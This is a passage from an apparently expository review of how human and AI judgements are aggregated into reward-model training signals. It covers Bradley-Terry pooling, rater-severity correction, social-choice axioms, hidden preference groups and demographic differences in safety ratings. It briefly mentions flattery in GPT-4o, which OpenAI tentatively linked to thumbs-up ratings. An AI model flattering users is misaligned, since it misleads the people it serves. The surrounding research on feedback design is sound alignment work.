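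Other studies of AI judges suggest that forced choices add both information and noise. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score the responses in 7,000 pairs from 0 to 100. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied although one response was better by the study's reference standard. When asked to compare those responses, GPT-5 nearly always chose one, and was right 78.5% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two smaller models often changed their choice when they repeated a comparison of responses with nearly equal scores. A comparison helps when the responses really differ in quality, but a single choice doesn't show whether they do.

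*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparisons over ratings can come from calibration. When language models reviewed academic papers, comparisons initially agreed better with human scores than ratings did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers evaluated each method at its own base rate, roughly how often it gave a favourable verdict. Comparing had therefore improved the overall level of the scores but not the order of the papers. Correcting ratings for how generous each judge is might have the same effect.

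None of these four studies of AI judges trained a reward model. A reward model trained on comparisons could plausibly learn to reward assertiveness more than one trained on ratings, but using ratings may not prevent superficial answers. For example, OpenAI tentatively linked flattery in GPT-4o to thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are ratings of single answers.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared the same reward model trained on ratings corrected by a full IRT rater model and on comparisons of the same responses. Wang and colleagues discarded outlying judgements and averaged the rest, without estimating raters' severity. Raj's PEBS corrects for individual raters only after the reward model has been trained. Yazdani and colleagues used item response theory to compute rewards, but they modelled the difficulty of criteria rather than the severity of raters.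 Studies of trained reward models therefore compare Bradley-Terry with ratings in their simplest form, and provide little evidence of how well a latent trait model could perform.

Correcting for rater severity might make little difference. If responses are assigned to raters at random, severity adds noise to the training targets, and a network trained on enough ratings will largely average it out. The correction would matter more if a harsh doctor rated all the medical answers, since regression would then train the network to score medical answers lower than others. This bias would affect only comparisons across topics, such as those made when filtering training data. A rater model could also give less weight to people whose ratings are mostly noise, which might improve comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

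A fair test would need a record of who made each judgement, which the public HelpSteer2 data lack. Both formats should get the same number of paid hours. Different people should do the rating and the comparing or, failing that, the same people should do them far enough apart to forget their earlier answers. New people should then judge the resulting language models in both formats, so that neither reward model benefits from being tested only in the format it was trained on.

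## Rater error or real disagreement

Suppose Hana rates an answer about chest pain two points lower than Lee does because it doesn't tell the user to see a doctor. She may be a harsh rater, or she may have a considered view of how cautious an AI system should be. Her rating is the same either way. The standard many-facet Rasch and Bradley-Terry models can't distinguish these explanations, and both can treat a difference in values as noise.

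### What each model does with a disagreement

If hardly any medical answers meet Hana's requirement, she will give nearly all of them low ratings. A severity correction then raises her ratings to compensate. The correction keeps her ranking of the answers but discards her standard, so answers she considers unsafe may score high enough for release. The psychiatrist who marked down nearly every response for lacking a reminder that it came from an AI was applying a similar standard.

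If only some answers fail Hana's requirement, a single severity value can't describe her ratings. They then fit the model poorly, and a supervisor who trusts the fit statistic may retrain or drop her.

The Bradley-Terry model can hide disagreement because it pools all raters' choices. Suppose half the raters choose A over B with probability 0.77 and the other half with probability 0.23. A wins 50% of the comparisons, so the two responses get equal scores even though each group has a clear preference. If the first group makes up 60% of raters, A wins about 55% of the time and its score is 0.22 higher than B's. The gap is 1.21 within the first group and −1.21 within the second, so the pooled scores show a mild preference for A that neither group has.

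Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two responses, valuing it at 1 and the first at 0.5. The other 10% find the second offensive, valuing it at −10 and the first at 0.5. The first response has the higher average value (0.5 against −0.1), but the second wins 56% of comparisons because a strong dislike counts as only one vote. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard approach can give too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones.

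Average ratings might not help here. If 90% of raters give the offensive response a 6 on a seven-point scale, the other 10% give it a 1, and everyone gives the other response a 5, the offensive response still has the higher mean, 5.5 compared with 5.0. But a developer who looked at the individual ratings would notice the 1s.

### When everyone prefers the same response

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. It judges voting methods by axioms, which are requirements that a reasonable method should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues apply these axioms to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They argue that the usual training method suits people who make noisy guesses at a shared truth, but not people whose values differ.

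One of the axioms Ge and colleagues use is Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one response to another, the combined ranking must put the preferred response higher. They prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate this axiom when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

The table gives a version of their example with specific numbers. Two thirds of raters value detail and warmth, with weights of 1 and 3. The other third dislike detail (a weight of −1) and don't care about warmth. The six responses form three pairs of near-copies, and every rater ranks all six.

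| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to majority | Value to minority | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| X′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Y′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.46 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The best-fitting weights are about 0.42 for detail and 0.09 for warmth. Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, yet Z′ gets the lower score. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the original proof contains an incorrect set of weights. The result still holds with the correct weights.

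*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the violation by comparing the weights to a limited budget. The two groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs. A large gap on any disputed pair raises the loss, because one group always voted the other way, and this keeps the weights small. Training then uses them mainly to fit the disputed pairs. Z and Z′ are so alike that putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

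The example shows that violations are possible, but not that they are common or serious. Putting two near-copies in the wrong order does little harm. The violation would disappear if every response could have its own score, as in the original Bradley-Terry model. A large neural network is more flexible than a weighted sum but less flexible than a model with a separate score for each response. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks, though their polynomial examples need more responses as the degree rises. They also note that large groups of raters will rarely be unanimous. The axiom matters more when a developer has a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treats each as a voter.

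Nasipuri and colleagues used a real dataset that records each annotator's choices, and let individual scores depart slightly from the weighted sum during training. The resulting weights violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than those from ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Violations therefore occur outside constructed examples, at least with simple reward models, and this method left most of them in place.

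### When the majority's favourite loses

Ge and colleagues' other main axiom, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the combined ranking must be that one. The Bradley-Terry model can violate this even when every response has its own score. If people compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks responses by their average share of wins, a voting method called the Borda count.

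Suppose three raters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so its average share of wins is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the Bradley-Terry model puts B first. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because B is every rater's first or second choice, while two of the five put A last.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues asked why training on human feedback works so well if it violates such basic axioms in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (June 2025). They prove that pairwise majority consistency holds if exactly one person judges every pair of responses. Each response then wins either 0% or 100% of the votes in each of its pairs. A response that beats all the others has the most wins, so it gets the highest score.

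It is realistic to assume that only one person judges each pair, since a second judgement doubles the cost, although most pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data had several judges. The condition that every pair is judged is realistic when people rank several responses to a prompt, as they did for InstructGPT. In datasets with only two responses per prompt, there is just one pair to judge, so this condition holds trivially, and the theorem guarantees only that the response chosen in the single vote gets the higher score.

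The larger difficulty is that the "majority" in this theorem is one person. Suppose we pick one of the same five raters at random to judge each pair. A, the majority's favourite, wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the votes form a cycle in the other 24% of cases. The scores match the recorded votes, so they often fail to rank A first. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, so it probably averages the single votes on similar pairs, which would give the Borda count again.

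Xiao and colleagues call the success "largely incidental", a result of limited budgets, and show that Pareto optimality can still fail under the same condition. They recommend training on the majority's verdict instead of the individual votes when several people judge each pair. This satisfies both axioms if the raters give complete rankings and each response can have its own score. But it discards the evidence that a minority exists, because it treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote.

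### Identifying hidden groups from choices

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers can't infer from raters' choices which raters share the same values if each rater makes only one choice between two responses. Their paper is the original source of the result that Raheja and Pochhi cite.

The proof uses two groups of equal size with opposite preferences. For example, half the raters might value a warm response at 2, a neutral one at 0 and a cold one at −2, while the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. The table compares these raters with a population in which everyone is indifferent.

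| | Two opposed groups | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer warm to neutral | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer neutral to cold | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer warm to cold | 50% | 50% |
| Choose warm from all three | 44% | 33% |
| Choose neutral from all three | 12% | 33% |
| Choose cold from all three | 44% | 33% |

No number of pairwise choices can distinguish the two populations, but choices among three responses can, because people in opposed groups rarely pick the middle one. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. It shows that one choice per person among three options is enough to recover how preferences vary across the population, if the options differ in enough ways. The theorem also assumes that people choose according to the logistic model. If they don't, few votes for the middle response might have another cause.

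The impossibility proof applies only when each rater makes one comparison. If the same person makes two, someone who prefers warm to neutral should usually prefer neutral to cold. With the opposed groups, a rater's two choices both favor the warmer option or both favor the colder one 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent. Two comparisons per person therefore distinguish these two populations, though they might not distinguish every pair. Factor-based reward models rely on such patterns in each rater's choices.

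Chidambaram and colleagues train language models for different types of rater. Their method estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, trains a separate model for each type using those probabilities as weights, and repeats the two steps. A final stage combines the models into one, limiting how much worse off any type is than it would be with its own model.

### Asking the same person twice

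An even split between two responses has at least three explanations. Each rater may be torn, the raters may form two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or everybody may think the responses are equally good and choose at random because the form doesn't allow ties. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices fit all three equally well. A developer should collect more votes in the first case, offer different answers to different users in the second, and do neither in the third.

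Having people judge the same pair twice distinguishes the first two explanations. When the two groups prefer A with probabilities 0.77 and 0.23, two different people disagree 50% of the time, but one person who judges the pair twice gives different answers only 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. If everybody were torn, both rates would be 50%. The gap between the two rates therefore measures how much of the disagreement is stable. To detect hidden ties, the developer also has to let people abstain or declare a tie.

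Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and their proof assumes that the second judgement is independent of the first, given the person's preferences. A real rater may remember the first answer and repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a firm preference. Leaving a few weeks between the two judgements should help. Repeating 100 comparisons would be enough to estimate the 35% with a standard error of about five percentage points.

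Repeated judgements can rule out random error but not a consistent mistake. A rater who has misread the instructions, or who always picks the longer response, will give the same answer when asked again.

### Asking for reasons

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study explained their ratings in interviews. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the user engaged, and the third emphasised the user's culture. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, which matter most for safety, and least about those on ADHD. Consistent gaps between raters reached 1.69 points on the five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that an average of their ratings is a compromise that represents none of those views.

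The interviews support this better than the statistics do. On one criterion, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as structured disagreement, worse than chance. However, a difference in severity is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 2 and two others gave every response a 4, alpha would be about −0.5, even though the raters didn't disagree about which responses were better. Such a gap could come from a difference in clinical philosophy or in how the raters read the scale.

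People can also invent reasons for their ratings afterwards, so a developer should check whether a stated reason predicts new ratings. The psychiatrist who wanted a reminder that the user was talking to an AI should rate the same response higher when that reminder is added. If the rating doesn't change, the stated reason doesn't explain the earlier ratings.

Raters' reasons also show when a disagreement rests on facts. If Hana marks a response down for a factual error, the developer can show Lee the error and ask for a new rating. If Lee lowers the rating, Lee had missed the error. If Lee agrees it is an error but still prefers the response for its warmth, the two raters weigh accuracy and warmth differently, and more information won't settle their disagreement.

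### Sorting raters into groups

A rater with unusual values can fit a model as poorly as a careless one, but the unusual rater's judgements follow a pattern, which other people may share. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, use multidimensional item response theory to look for such patterns. Ten annotators each labelled the same 3,000 social media comments on immigration as racist or not. The model is:

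P(annotator j labels comment i racist) = Φ(discrimination_j × severity_ig − threshold_j)

Φ is the normal curve, and g is the annotator's group. Severity is how racist the comment is by that group's standard, and the threshold is the annotator's own strictness. The model assigns each annotator to one group and infers the number of groups from the data.

The annotators disagreed widely. One labelled 379 comments racist and another 1,575, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389. All ten agreed that only 5.2% of the comments were racist and that 23.8% were not. The model divided the annotators into two groups, whose severity scales correlated at 0.60. If the severities are normally distributed, the groups would rank about 30% of pairs of comments in opposite orders. No correction for strictness could remove that disagreement. It was concentrated on politically charged language, where annotators differed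 over what was opinion and what was hatred.

This approach separates three kinds of annotator that a simpler model may confuse. Strict annotators have low thresholds because they readily call a comment racist, careless annotators have low discrimination, and annotators with a different idea of racism belong to another group. But ten annotators are too few to show how common either view is, and collecting 30,000 labels to sort ten people is expensive. Annotators who misunderstood the instructions in the same way would also look like a group, so the developer still needs to ask a group's members why they answer as they do.

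### Choosing whose judgement is the standard

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) object to putting all raters on a common calibrated scale. They argue that standard item response models do this even though people perceive harm differently, and treat whatever doesn't fit as "misfit or residual error". Their alternative allows for differences in how raters perceive severity, and measures how well each rater's scores follow a chosen reference.

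Two measures assess how a rater uses the scale. The first tests whether each step up in the rater's score, from 0 to 4, goes with a higher chance that the reference label is "harmful". The second tests whether the rater scores harmful items higher than harmless ones. A rater who reliably separates safe from unsafe images but uses 1, 2 and 3 almost interchangeably can do well on the second measure and badly on the first.

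Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images, grouping the raters by ethnicity, age and gender. Compared with the verdict of trained raters who followed written guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. Compared with the rest of the crowd, Black groups scored lowest on both. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole missed.

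The Black raters had not changed their ratings between the two tests. If a developer had given less weight to raters who disagree with the crowd, the Black raters would have had less influence. Using the guidelines would have given the developer less reason to do this. Reliability models such as BBQ also risk reducing the influence of raters like these.

Raj found on PRISM that demographic groups are only a rough guide to how individuals rate. Mishra and colleagues warn that neither their measures nor item response theory can explain why groups differ. They advise developers to inspect the images on which a group differs from the reference, rather than exclude the group for differing.
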